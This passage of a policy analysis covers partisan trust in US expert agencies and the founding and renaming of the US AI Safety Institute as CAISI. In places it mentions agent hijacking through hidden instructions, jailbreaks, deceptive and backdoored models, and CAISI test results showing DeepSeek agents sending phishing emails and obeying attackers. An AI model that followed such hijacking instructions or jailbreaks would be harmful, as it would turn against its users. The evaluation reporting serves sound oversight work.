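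Kuang, Weber and Xie (2025), in *Central Bank Communication with the Polarized Public*, surveyed 5,532 people on inauguration day. A majority, 57%, considered the Fed politically neutral, while 31% thought it favored the other party and 12% thought it favored their own. Democrats and Republicans gave it similar ratings for independence, and both trusted it more than independents did. Among agencies with polling this detailed, the Fed comes closest to having the trust of both parties, but a small gap in one month does not outweigh two decades in which the parties swapped places in trusting it more.

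In *Perceived Political Bias of the Federal Reserve*, Kuang, Weber and Xie (2024) asked people how they would see the Fed if Trump won the 2024 election. Their answers implied that an overwhelming majority would think it favored Republicans. On inauguration day in 2025, only 25% thought so, up from 15% in April 2024. Surveys that ask people to predict their own partisanship may therefore overstate how partisan they become.

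In the 2025 survey, Kuang and colleagues also told some people about the Fed governors' long terms, others about the Fed's nonpartisan goals and others about its record on inflation. These messages increased trust in the Fed and reduced the perception that it was biased, which suggests that agencies may be able to gain trust by explaining themselves.

### The CDC: trust fell on one side and barely rose on the other

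Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. By April, KFF found that Republicans' trust in the CDC for vaccine information had risen by about 10 points since 2023, while Democrats' trust had fallen. The parties seemed to be starting to trade positions, but later polls found overall trust in the CDC near its pandemic-era low after changes to the vaccine schedule, with even some Republicans wary (CIDRAP, *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes*; Washington Examiner, *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*).

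| Trust the CDC on vaccines | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 88% | about 40% | almost 50 points |
| April 2025 | about 70% | 51% | about 19 points |
| January 2026 | 55% | 43% | 12 points |

Democrats had been the agency's strongest supporters, but their trust in it fell 33 points in a little over two years. Republicans' trust ended up about where it began, so the gap between the parties shrank. Similarly, in Zhang's experiment, one side lost far more trust in *Nature* than the other gained.

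The president's party cannot explain all of this. Unlike the EPA in the citrus experiment, the CDC changed its advice. Around the start of 2026, it cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases for which it recommends vaccinating all children. A Democrat who trusted the old schedule had a reason other than party loyalty to distrust the new one. Soon after the change, KFF's *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026) found that only 44% of adults were confident in federal health agencies' recommendations on childhood vaccines.

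Approval of federal health agencies did switch from one party to the other. In a 2026 Harvard poll reported in PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*, 80% of Republicans approved of what the agencies had done since Trump returned to office, compared with 14% of Democrats. Many Republicans evidently like what the administration is doing to the CDC without believing what the CDC tells them. Measuring only approval would have made the reversal look complete.

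Some of this distrust may not be partisan. The University of Florida's *Support for scientific funding doesn’t have to be partisan* (2026) attributes distrust of the CDC and other science agencies mainly to "scientific populism", a suspicion of scientific elites that crosses party lines. People with that attitude might still distrust an agency after their own party takes control of it.

The public also distinguishes between an agency's leaders and its staff. In a February 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 67% of Americans were confident in the career scientists at three federal health agencies, while 43% were confident in the agencies' leaders, according to CIDRAP's *Americans increasingly trust career scientists, not leaders, at CDC, NIH, and FDA*. A later administration could perhaps rebuild trust by replacing the leaders, if the scientists have not left by then.

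### The Bureau of Labor Statistics: an accusation of bias

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the official US figures on jobs and prices. Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, on August 1, 2025, after the bureau sharply revised its recent estimates of job growth. He said the numbers were rigged against him and called her a "Biden Political Appointee" (Jacobson, 2025, *Trump’s baseless ‘manipulated’ data claim in firing BLS chief Erika McEntarfer*).

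Biden had nominated McEntarfer, but the commissioner does not produce the job estimates and sees them only shortly before publication, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025). William Beach, the commissioner in Trump's first term, called the complaints "totally groundless" in The Washington Times (2025). McEntarfer was in the second year of a four-year term, but the fixed term did not keep her in the job. Among the protections that Lewis studied, fixed terms had the weakest evidence behind them.

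Two weeks later, a poll by the Napolitan News Service (2025) found that 47% of voters considered the bureau's data at least somewhat reliable and 46% did not. Only 24% thought officials released data neutrally, while 68% thought they played politics with it. These are poor results for an agency that economists generally trust, but a single poll taken after the firing cannot show that the firing caused them. Trust in the federal government was already low in spring 2025, at 33%, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Trust in government remains low, with significant partisan shifts* (2025), and had been a minority view for more than four decades. Without comparable polling by party from before August, the BLS case cannot show whether trust follows the party in power.

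Investors and businesses may have reacted more clearly. Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, found that measures of uncertainty about economic policy rose sharply after the firing. They estimate from the likely effect on the economy that preserving trust in official statistics is worth about $25 for every $1 of the bureau's budget, though they call this a back-of-the-envelope figure. The bad jobs numbers came out on the same day as the firing, so it is hard to know how much each contributed to the rise in uncertainty.

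### CISA: attacked by the president who founded it

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which is separate from the AI center CAISI) helps protect power grids, water systems and elections from hackers. In 2018, Trump signed the law that created it. Kathy Boockvar, Pennsylvania's top election official in 2020 under a Democratic governor, called its resources one of the Trump administration's "great successes" in Route Fifty's *Trump’s cuts to federal cybersecurity agency CISA leave election officials worried* (2025).

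Republicans turned against the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for two reasons. Its first director, Chris Krebs, publicly contradicted Trump's claims that fraud had decided the 2020 election, and Trump fired him. CISA had also alerted social media companies to false information about voting, which many Republicans came to see as censorship. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) cites a source familiar with Trump's thinking who said that when Trump hears the agency's name, he thinks of Krebs rather than of chemical plants and dams.

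In 2025 the agency lost more than a third of its staff through layoffs, buyouts and early retirements, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026). It stopped funding external election security programs and ended much of its help for state and local election officials. Election work was a small part of what the agency did, but it led to cuts far beyond elections, including to its capacity to hunt for hackers in important networks. In 2026 Trump proposed cutting the agency's 2027 budget by as much as $707 million.

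CISA was not a likely target according to Lewis's research on agency survival. It was established by statute, and the party that founded it was in power when it was cut, under the same president, Donald Trump. The statute may have helped the agency survive, but it did not protect the staff. There is also little sign that voters demanded the cuts. Trump's grievance against Krebs and the complaints about censorship are enough to explain them, even if most people have never heard of CISA.

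### Substitutes and what they cost

People who stop trusting an agency still need the service it provided. The clearest case of the party out of power building a replacement for a federal expert agency came in September 2025, when the Democratic governors of California, Oregon and Washington announced the West Coast Health Alliance to issue their own vaccine recommendations. Hawaii soon joined, and several northeastern states formed a similar group.

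The public seems open to replacements for the CDC. If the CDC and the American Medical Association disagreed about a vaccine's safety, 34% of respondents would accept the association's advice and 15% the CDC's, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Trust in Career Scientists Higher Among Public Than CDC, NIH, FDA Leaders*. But trust in state public health agencies, another possible replacement, also fell, from 80% in 2025 to 66% in 2026, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year*. State agencies are ahead of the CDC, which is at 50%, because they lost less trust over that period.

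In election security, by contrast, a national center that shared warnings about hackers with local election offices lost its federal funding in March 2025 and began charging for membership to survive. It now reaches fewer offices, and those that cannot pay go without, according to a letter from Senator Padilla's office (2026). The losses fell on election offices in states run by either party. After the BLS firing, people have so far mostly expressed a preference for private data rather than switched to it. In a Napolitan poll, 59% of voters said they would trust private data over government data. Private employment estimates often rely on official statistics to correct for the businesses they miss, so they would be less useful if the official figures deteriorated.

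A rival to a government AI evaluator would be harder to create than a rival vaccine schedule. State health officials can read the same published trials as the CDC, but the most informative tests of an AI model often require special access, which developers can refuse. A party that lost faith in the federal evaluator might have to rely on private testers the companies choose, or on the companies' own results.

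## 2023 and 2024: the US AI Safety Institute is founded without a law of its own

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during an international AI safety summit in Britain. A few days earlier, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 on the development and use of AI. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it without one.

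Biden's order covered civil rights, privacy and national security as well as innovation, according to TIME. It also required companies developing the most powerful models to keep the government informed about their work. According to the Department of Commerce (2023), the order gave duties to the department, which set up the institute inside NIST to help carry them out. News reports often say that the order itself created the institute. Because the department set it up, canceling the order would take away the institute's original assignment without closing it.

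The headline of the Commerce Department's announcement began "At the Direction of President Biden". In the citrus experiment, simply naming a president from the other party reduced trust in the EPA's science. Congressional staff read the department's press releases, though few voters do.

### Ten million dollars and two willing companies

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi, a longtime NIST scientist, as its chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. An insider recalls in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that Kelly came from the White House and that the institute's main purpose was to design and run the tests that leading AI companies had already agreed to in voluntary commitments to the administration.

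Congress gave the institute some money but no authorization. NIST could spend "up to $10 million" a year on it, according to a letter to Congress from a coalition including Public Knowledge (2025), while NIST's overall budget fell by more than 10%. In July 2024 the institute got an additional, one-time $10 million from a government fund for modernizing technology.

A consortium of companies, universities and other organizations worked with the institute on guidelines. It had about 280 members by the order's first anniversary, according to the Department of Commerce. Companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta signed up, but Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla did not, Fortune (2025) reported.

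On August 29, 2024, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after their release, and work with it to study how to measure and reduce risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* adds that the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding.

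The American and British institutes soon jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development, and the institutes published the results in November and December 2024. Within about a year of its founding, the American institute was doing the work its founders intended.

### What the next president could change alone

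Almost everything about the institute depended on decisions by the president or his appointees. Without asking Congress, a new president could:

- cancel Executive Order 14110, including the reporting requirements for developers
- cancel Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum, which made the institute companies' "primary" government contact for voluntary testing
- have the commerce secretary rename the institute, move it or close it
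- replace the director and dismiss most of the staff, who were still in the probation period when new federal employees are easiest to fire
- change what the institute tested and what it published
- renegotiate or end its agreements with companies, the consortium and foreign partners
- spend less than $10 million on it, since the law set a maximum and no minimum

A president could not abolish NIST, which Congress had created, or raise the spending limit. He also could not give the institute legal duties that his successor would have to respect.

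President Trump's January 2025 order on AI told officials to review all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under Biden's order, according to the Federal Register (2025). Companies' cooperation proved more stable than the institute's legal position. Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) reported in February that no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments.

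### Effective altruism and its funders

Early complaints about the institute came from both parties. In December 2023, Republicans and Democrats on the House Science Committee criticized NIST for planning to award research grants connected to the institute without announcing a competition. One possible recipient was RAND, a think tank whose senior staff had contributed extensively to Biden's order. According to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a Politico article, RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is a major funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement worry that AI could cause a global catastrophe.

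In March 2024, some NIST employees reportedly threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with ties to the effective altruism movement. They feared that his views would compromise the institute's objectivity. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* relied on at least two anonymous sources, so the extent of the revolt is uncertain. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists replied that Biden's order had asked NIST to study chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for that work. But he also sympathized with the scientists, because NIST was used to careful physical measurement and had never tried to test for hypothetical risks. Christiano became the institute's head of AI safety.

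Neither dispute was partisan. Critics of effective altruism mostly complained that its concern with future catastrophes drew attention from present problems such as bias and misinformation. Republicans would soon accuse NIST of focusing too much on those problems.

Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, criticized the Biden administration over outside funding for federal AI staff. On July 1, 2024, he wrote to Raimondo about a law that lets universities and nonprofits lend employees to federal agencies while still paying their salaries. Citing a newspaper report, he said that Moskovitz was paying for fellows in AI jobs at the Commerce Department and elsewhere. Cruz concluded that large technology companies were shaping the administration's AI policy from the inside to keep out competitors (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He asked for a list of everyone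 working at the department under such arrangements.

The letter contains little evidence about the institute itself. The only staff member Cruz named was Christiano, whom he mistakenly called the institute's head. Cruz objected that Christiano had once worked at OpenAI, not that an outside funder was paying him. Moskovitz is a philanthropist, not an AI company, though he was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

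That article is about White House staff, but Ben Buchanan's reply in it applies more widely. Buchanan, a Biden adviser whose university had received Open Philanthropy money, said that he had followed all the ethics rules, that he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The article also notes that donors often support people who already agree with them, so a shared opinion does not prove that the donor dictated it. But even when everyone follows the rules, a foundation can influence policy by paying for people with certain views to become the available experts.

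### Safety as censorship

The other main charge was that "AI safety" meant controlling what AI models could say. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel Biden's order and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", according to The Washington Times (2024). In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party pledged to repeal what it called a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". The pledge did not mention the institute.

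Cruz told the Commerce Committee that a bill to authorize the institute would write into law a "radical AI Safety Institute run by White House political officials" and people from big technology companies, MeriTalk reported. He pointed to NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI, which listed misinformation, environmental harm and the amplification of "historical, societal and systemic biases". In his letter to Raimondo, he had called "algorithmic discrimination" an alarmist phrase that could be used to justify censorship.

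NIST's guidance did cover the subjects Cruz raised, and the institute's own assignments included ways to detect AI-generated content, which a suspicious reader could see as a first step toward controlling speech. But the institute's joint tests with Britain were about biology, hacking and software. The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *On the US AI Safety Institute* defends the institute for this kind of work, arguing that the government needs to know whether advanced AI could help malicious people cause catastrophic harm, and that closing the institute would only force officials to rebuild the same capacity elsewhere.

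By February 2025 Cruz's office was also arguing that the institute rested on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe.'" This objection is harder to answer than the complaint about censorship. An administration can address the censorship complaint by removing bias and misinformation from an evaluator's task list, as the Trump administration later did, but someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to want the remaining tests.

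### A bill with sponsors from both parties

In April 2024, Commerce Committee chair Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. The bill would have authorized the institute and directed it to develop voluntary standards with industry. It also provided for AI testing facilities at the national laboratories, prize competitions for researchers and cooperation with allies. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) lists four Democrats, four Republicans and one independent as sponsors.

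Much of the industry wanted the bill to pass. More than 45 technology companies and advocacy groups wrote to the committee's leaders in July, including Amazon, the AI policy nonprofit ARI and the technology trade association ITI. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft also endorsed the bill that week, according to Transformer. In the July letter's main appeal, as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*, the signatories warned that without the institute the United States could lose its lead in setting AI standards to other countries. They said little there about catastrophe. In October, ITI and ARI (2024) asked the leaders of both parties in Congress to authorize the institute before the end of the year.

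These letters answered the claim that the institute would hold American companies back. They did much less to answer the charge of regulatory capture, since the institute would be testing some of the companies that were asking Congress to keep it. A senior Republican aide had already told Axios that the administration's hiring from technology companies was evidence of such capture.

The Commerce Committee took up the bill on July 31. Cruz proposed replacing the whole text with a ten-year moratorium on AI regulations based on Biden's order or similar documents. No other senator supported him, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). The committee accepted another of his amendments, which would have the White House tell agencies not to base AI policies on the idea that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. It then approved the bill by voice vote.

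A voice vote does not record how each senator voted, so some Republicans may have opposed the bill. At the same meeting, a bill to give researchers access to AI computing resources passed 19 to seven, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024). But Cruz found no ally for his moratorium, which suggests that, in July, most Republicans on the committee did not see the institute as a threat worth fighting. They could reject what they saw as left-wing ideology in AI policy and still keep the institute.

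The House Science Committee approved its own version on September 11, also by voice vote. The bill, introduced by California Republican Jay Obernolte, had Democratic cosponsors and endorsements from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It would have renamed the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat and a cosponsor, acknowledged that the mission would stay the same but said the new name could cause confusion at home and abroad. Four months before Trump returned to office, even a bill meant to protect the institute would have removed "safety" from its name.

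The committee argued more about money. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, wanted to remove the bill's $10 million funding level so that Congress could provide more, and pointed to larger budgets in Britain and Canada. Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman, replied that this would be a blank check and that $10 million was already twice what NIST had spent on all its AI work that year, according to FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills passed*. Stevens withdrew her amendment. Both sides wanted the institute to exist, and this was an ordinary disagreement about spending.

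### Why Congress did not pass it

Neither chamber voted on its bill. DLA Piper's *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024) had warned in September that the calendar was a bigger obstacle than controversy, because Congress was about to leave for the election campaign. Supporters hoped to attach the text to the annual defense policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. After the election, Republicans were the most optimistic about getting it passed, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*.

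Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, were negotiating an AI package for the defense bill. When lawmakers released the final text in early December, Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) reported that the deal "didn't materialize". Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away after the election. Axios attributed the failure to a few of them, including Cruz, the incoming chairman of the Commerce Committee, and later wrote that Cruz had "killed the bill".

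The bill needed the defense package because little time was left in the session, and it was left out largely because Cruz opposed it. His arguments had changed little since July, but the election had given him much more power. It probably also made other Republicans less willing to fight him, since in a few weeks their party would control the presidency and both chambers and could write its own law. Democrats had missed a chance to move the bill earlier. Schumer, himself a sponsor, controlled the Senate's schedule throughout, and Cantwell did not formally send the bill to the full Senate until December 18.

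In *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that Biden's order "quickly politicized this issue" and stopped the progress that both parties had been making toward legislation. The order did give Cruz his main argument. But four Republican senators sponsored the AI Safety Institute's bill after Biden issued the order, and committees in both chambers approved versions of it months later, so the order alone did not end cooperation.

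There is also little sign that voters did. Polls in 2023 and 2024 generally found support in both parties for government testing of AI, and the dispute over the institute was among a small number of senators, staff members and lobbyists. Its immediate effect was to leave the institute without a statute as power changed hands in 2025. In the worked example based on Carpenter and Lewis's model, that is when a statute helped most.

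Young planned to try again. He said in December that nobody had ever offered "a substantive objection" to the policy, and that he would be "happy to call it something else".

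## 2025: the US institute is renamed and given new priorities

President Trump canceled Biden's AI order within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025. That ended the requirement for companies to share safety data on their most advanced systems with the government, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up itself, stayed open. Over the next six months it lost its director and part of its agenda and was renamed, but it kept testing models.

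### The threatened cuts

On Trump's first day, the White House personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees, according to the Hyperdimensional essay that defended the institute. Most of the institute's staff were on probation. NIST's director had stepped down at the start of the year, and in early February Elizabeth Kelly announced that she was leaving the institute. A few days later, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Axios (2025) reported that the institute's employees had not been invited to the summit.

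On February 19, news outlets reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, wrote that the institute seemed "effectively done for". The institute's defenders appealed to national security. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the nonprofit that had lobbied for the institute's bill in 2024, called the cuts "a gift to China". Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the country would lose its ability to notice when AI was likely to create nuclear and biological risks.

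Dozens of people at NIST lost their jobs, but the institute narrowly avoided major cuts by DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have played a part, since he would need people who could write AI standards. At his confirmation hearing, he had praised NIST's AI scientists and said he wanted the world to adopt American standards, on the "light-touch" model already used in cybersecurity.

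### New terms for outside partners

In March, NIST sent new instructions to the scientists who partner with the institute. It removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills its agreement expected of members, and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also dropped the development of tools for tracing the origin of content and labeling AI-generated material, and asked one working group for testing tools that would "expand America's global AI position". These details come from EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a Wired story.

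The new phrase echoed Trump's January order calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Whether a model leans left or right is reasonable to measure, and researchers of various political views have tried. But by then "ideological bias" was the administration's own term for what it disliked about existing models. NIST had also long guarded a reputation for staying out of politics, as Whitford (2025) noted in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*.

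The partners quoted by Wired disagreed about how much the changes mattered. One, who requested anonymity for fear of reprisal, predicted that AI would become "unfair, discriminatory, unsafe". Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit research group Eleuther, was less alarmed. She thought the changes came more or less directly from the White House and that "rewriting the plan was necessary to continue to exist". Wired could not establish whether anyone at the White House had taken part, or whether the new wording would change most researchers' daily work.

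If Biderman was right, the institute was giving up the work that most annoyed the new majority to keep the rest, much as the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research had done with its guidelines. But the institute got its new name within three months, while the agency's took three years.

### "Pro-innovation, pro-science"

On May 29, Axios reported that the institute would be renamed the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and that a draft press release listed largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries. Five days later, Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). So at least some officials in the Trump administration were willing to keep the word "safety", which a Republican-led House committee had tried to remove in 2024.

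In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick began his announcement with "Under the direction of President Trump". The department's 2023 announcement of the institute had opened in almost the same way, with Biden's name. Lutnick then complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

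This was a strange description of an institute that had never regulated anyone, and it was also hard to follow. Paulo Carvão, a technology policy fellow at Harvard and former IBM executive, pointed out the next day that Lutnick promised to free innovators from national security standards and, in the following sentence, to keep their systems secure to those standards.

Lutnick's task list was more sober. CAISI would sign voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests for national security risks, compare American systems with those of adversaries, and develop test methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. It would remain part of NIST. A week later, NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, presented the change to the agency's advisory committee. The published slides (NIST, 2025) covered the new name, the president's direction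 and the center's role as industry's point of contact, but left out the complaint about censorship.

### The AI Action Plan and the order on "woke AI"

On July 23, the White House published its AI Action Plan, and Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said at the signing, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

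The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived by AGORA, contains both political and technical assignments. The administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that use AI. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, noted that this instruction did not quite match what the framework specifically mentions. Misinformation does appear in NIST's separate guidance on generative AI, which Senator Cruz had attacked in 2024.

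CAISI itself was to study China's most advanced models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish the results "as appropriate". It was also to:

- help other federal agencies run their own evaluations, and bring them together with researchers at least twice a year
- help collect and distribute intelligence on foreign AI projects that could affect national security
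- work with the Pentagon's research agency on interpretability (how a model arrives at its outputs), control and resistance to attack
- help organize a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems

Interpretability and control are central subjects of AI safety research. The plan argues for them on the grounds that the military cannot rely on systems whose behavior nobody can predict, and it acknowledges that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. Most of that passage is consistent with the views of people who worried about AI catastrophes in 2023.

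The order on "woke AI" lets federal agencies buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers of those models must not deliberately build partisan judgments into the models' answers. AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) summarizes the order's terms, which include exceptions for national security systems. Trump assigned the guidance to the White House budget office, not CAISI, so the center did not have to rule on whether American companies' models were too left-wing, which would have made it look partisan whatever it concluded.

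Critics still considered the policy political. A commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, compared it to top-down censorship. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the prospect of companies disclosing more about their models, but warned that officials could use vague language about ideology to exclude developers they disliked.

### The mandate before and after

| | AI Safety Institute, 2023–2024 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
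|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deceptive models, AI-generated content | "Demonstrable" risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons; backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models |
| Risks dropped | None | Fairness, misinformation, labeling of AI-generated content |
| Clients | AI developers, about 280 consortium members, the White House | AI developers, defense and intelligence agencies, other agencies that want to test AI |
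| Foreign role | Joint tests and common methods with allies | Resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation, US "dominance" of international standards |
| Language | "Safe and trustworthy" innovation | "Pro-innovation, pro-science", national security, "ideological bias" |

Some of the changes are smaller than they look. Lutnick made CAISI the "primary point of contact" in government for industry on testing, a role Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had already given the institute. Lutnick's list of risks omits deceptive models, but the Action Plan's research on control partly addresses that risk.

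CAISI's foreign role changed less in practice than in its official description. A June 2025 essay in Tech Policy Press criticized the center for seeming interested in "capture" of other countries' standards rather than collaboration, but acknowledged that the old institute had also been a place for the United States to show its dominance. Thirteen months after the renaming, CAISI and the British institute tested a Chinese model together and published the results under both names.

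The institute's technical work continued after the renaming. It had begun studying agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it does something harmful, and NIST still called this a key area of focus for CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept cooperating. In the summer of 2026, CAISI was still testing versions of their models with some safeguards switched off, which it could not have done without their help.

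### Continuity or a change of priorities?

ARI welcomed the renaming. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie), Carson describes it as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and as a sign of bipartisan support among lawmakers, industry and the public. ARI also pointed out that NIST's work on frontier AI began in Trump's first term. ARI wanted Congress to give the center more money and authority, so it had good reason to tell Republicans that the center was partly their creation, but its description of the core tests was accurate.

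Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) took the opposite view in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*. They argued that the old institute stood for reducing long-term risks and answering to the public, and that the new one put speed and competitiveness first. In their view, a focus on security is easier to measure but may be too narrow, because it leaves out wider and slower harms. They also noted that OpenAI had asked the White House in March to "reimagine" the institute as a single "front door" to the government for AI companies, which is close to what the company got three months later.

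Carvão and colleagues argue that the public wanted something else, based on their analysis of 10,068 comments that people and organizations sent to the White House about the Action Plan. Nearly 94% of civil society groups stressed safety, responsible AI and the public interest, while 41% of large technology companies favored moving faster. But people who write to the White House about AI policy are not typical voters, and most of the large companies did not argue for speed.

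Both descriptions fit the facts because they cover different things. The center tested for nearly the same dangerous abilities as before, which is what ARI examined, but the purpose of the tests and whom they served changed, as Carvão and his coauthors found. Measured by the four parts of durability, the institute kept its function, lost its name, and had its mandate narrowed in some areas and extended in others. Most of its staff seem to have kept their jobs despite the threatened purge, although their director left.

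Until then, the administration had directed what the center examined, as elected governments normally do. No public evidence suggested that officials had changed a result. Outsiders got their first good chance to check when CAISI evaluated Chinese models, because it published its scores alongside a politician's account of what they meant.

### DeepSeek, September 2025

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models' weights (the numbers that make a model work) and run the models on their own computers. Its R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. In April, months before CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) called the company "a profound threat to our nation's security".

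CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some public and others it had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results. The phishing figures below come from Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, and the figures on Chinese Communist Party narratives come from Ticong (2025), *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

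| Test | DeepSeek | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Answered openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | 94% | 8% |
| Sent phishing emails when hijacked | 48% | 0% (leading US model) |
| Repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, in English | 5% | 2–3% |
| Repeated the same narratives, in Chinese | 12% | 2–3% |

A jailbreak is a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. CAISI also found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those using leading US models to follow an attacker's instructions. These security gaps are too large for small changes in method to remove. Headlines gave as much attention to the finding that DeepSeek's models repeated "four times as many" Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models, but repeating them was uncommon in both countries' models. CAISI measured this with 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history,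 politics and foreign relations.

CAISI wrote that the best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap varied widely by subject. In scores that CAISI republished in December, GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, GPT-5 scored 89.8% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 89%.

The result also depends on which American model DeepSeek is compared with. DeepSeek V3.1 did better than gpt-oss, the only American model in the test with downloadable weights, on six of the eight benchmarks in that list, and better than Opus 4 on three. These numbers support the conclusion that the best American model is ahead but not, at least outside hacking, that American models in general are.

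In its 69-page report, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were weaker at hacking and programming and much easier to misuse. Lutnick's conclusion in the press release went further. He thanked "President Trump's AI Action Plan", said the report was clear that "American AI dominates", and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". According to MeriTalk, CAISI's technical staff had written that they were not endorsing any model or claiming that one was superior, and had described the limits of their methods.

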